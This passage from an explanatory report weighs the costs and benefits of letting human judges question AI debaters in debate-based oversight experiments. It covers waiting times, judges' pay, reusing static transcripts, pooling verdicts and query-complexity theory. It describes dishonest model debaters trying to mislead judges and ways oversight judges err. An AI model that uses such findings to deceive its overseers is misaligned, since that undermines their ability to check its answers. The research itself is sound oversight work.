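The rest comes from overconfidence, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily. A judge who is right 84% of the time averages −0.63 before penalties by always reporting 84%, but −1.08 by always reporting 99%. At 99%, each mistake scores −6.6, while each correct verdict scores only about one point more than a coin flip. A judge who always reports 99% therefore has to be right more than 85% of the time to match the coin flip's average score.

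Consultancy was useful despite its low scores, at least for someone who only needs to know which answer is more likely to be right, because it improved accuracy. The score matters more to someone who relies on the credences, for example to decide which verdicts need a second look. The turn penalty doesn't reflect the cost of a judge's time.

### Waiting, pay and model calls

The score also leaves out the time people spend waiting for each other. Michael and colleagues let participants take their turns whenever they liked, but asked debaters to work during set hours each week so that debates would move faster. Delays still occurred, and in the debate about "The Cool War", the judge's misreading of the honest side's evidence went uncorrected until the following week. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, which the researchers attribute to the complexity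 of the design, engineering and logistics.

Using models as debaters removes most of the waiting. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the software generated each static debate in full before the judge opened it. For an interactive debate, it could generate only the first round in advance, and each later round typically took 30 to 60 seconds. A judge of a three-round debate therefore waited one or two minutes in total.

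Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour and report more than 1,000 hours of judging. They don't separate the hours for static and interactive sessions, so we can't calculate how much time questioning added. Dividing the hours by all 6,476 judgements gives a little over nine minutes each, or about $5.40. If a judge sat idle during the one or two minutes of waiting, that would add $0.58 to $1.17, and writing the questions would take more time. At $5.40 each, the roughly 3,200 judgements needed to reliably detect a three-point benefit from questions would cost about $17,000 in judges' pay.

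The debates in this experiment had a fixed length, so the judge's questions didn't add speeches. Letting a judge prolong the debate would require more model calls. In the final trial, the software picked each speech from 16 drafts and generated three candidates for every draft in case some broke the length limits. Under those settings, one more round would have required 96 candidate speeches. The debaters' prompts also include the whole story and the transcript so far, so each round gives the models more text to process.

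### Reusing a transcript

Any number of judges can read the same static debate. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates and used them in most of their experiments, collecting 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. If each judge had questioned the debaters, nearly every judgement would have required a new debate.

Researchers can also alter a static transcript to check for bias. Model judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each static debate in both orders. They could reuse the same debate because the debaters never referred to each other by name or letter. Human judges use names and letters in their questions, so researchers have to run an interactive debate again with the positions reversed.

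The debates that Michael and colleagues collected include the first judge's credences and comments, so a second judge who reads one can't give an independent opinion. Deleting the first judge's turns removes these hints but can make the speeches hard to follow. In "The Cool War", for example, the dishonest debater's last speech begins by agreeing to a request and explaining that the passage is too long to quote in full. Without the request, a reader wouldn't know which passage the debater meant or that the judge had already asked for it once.

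### More judges or more questions

The time a judge spends on questions could instead go toward another judge's verdict. When Khan and colleagues pooled different judges' verdicts on each debated question, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The test had only 47 questions, so each accounts for about two percentage points, but the improvement is still much larger than any that researchers have found from letting judges question the debaters.

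Each pooled judgement came from its own debate transcript. In the interactive debates, each judge questioned a separate pair of debaters, and the researchers pooled only the final verdicts. No judge saw another's questions, so pooling didn't spread one judge's leanings to the rest.

The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if six people read one transcript. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. More readers of the same transcript can make up for one who overlooks an argument, but they can't use a quotation that the honest debater never found. A new transcript gives the honest side another chance to find it. Because poor quotations were the most common cause of error in these debates, much of the gain may have come from the new transcripts. If so, being unable to reuse transcripts matters less, because the best results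 would require new ones anyway.

The benefit of pooling judges' votes also depends on how accurate each judge is. If three judges are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 96% of the time. If each is right only 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time. The human results of Carro and colleagues are close to this second case. After reading a debate, individuals were right about 61% of the time, and confidence-weighted votes by small groups were right 65.3% of the time. The paper reports a much larger gain for weighted voting because it compares this result with the groups' 45.8% accuracy before reading the debate.

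In the same study, having the judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. Small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a coordinator, and individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Independent votes take less time because the judges don't need to meet. Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The panels consisted of copies of one model, which probably made many of the same mistakes.

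Adding judges is thus the safer way to improve accuracy, but questioning may gain more per minute. Going from one judge to three adds about 18 minutes of work and, in the ideal case above, eight points of accuracy. If questioning adds three minutes to a session, it would need to improve accuracy by only about 1.3 points to gain as much per minute. The experiment by Khan and colleagues was far too small to detect a benefit of that size.

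### Cheaper ways to question

Letting the debaters do the questioning saves the judge time. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, debaters cross-examine copies of each other. This is more work for the debaters, but the judge reads only the answer they choose to show, which is at most 200 characters long. The researchers say this seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse how little a judge could read in principle. They define a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the transcript and the original problem, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation made up of simple logical steps called gates. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second points to one it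 says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, then checks whether the output follows from the inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

The paper also proves that this saving extends to any problem that an efficient debate can settle. The judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's length. The judge never has to speak, so the debaters can finish before the judge arrives, and many judges can check the same transcript. But the result is purely theoretical and assumes that the second debater always finds the error. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, since an expert might need an hour to judge a single yes-or-no step.

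A model could also ask questions on the judge's behalf, which would let developers prepare the whole transcript in advance without revealing any person's leanings. Khan and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from questions written by models, but neither study included debates in which a model asked the questions and a person judged.

A third option is to start with a static debate and allow questions only if the judge is still unsure at the end. In static debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the remaining verdicts must have been right only about 77% of the time. About a third of the debates therefore contained about two-thirds of the mistakes. These figures suggest that allowing questions only in those debates would avoid most of the interactive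 sessions while still giving judges a chance to correct most of their errors.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of discarding uncertain verdicts, but they didn't reopen those debates for questioning. Their results therefore show where the mistakes were, but not how many of them questioning would have fixed. Reopening only the uncertain debates also relies on judges knowing when they are unsure. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right only 75% of the time, so a rule that skipped questioning for these judges would have left a quarter of their verdicts wrong.
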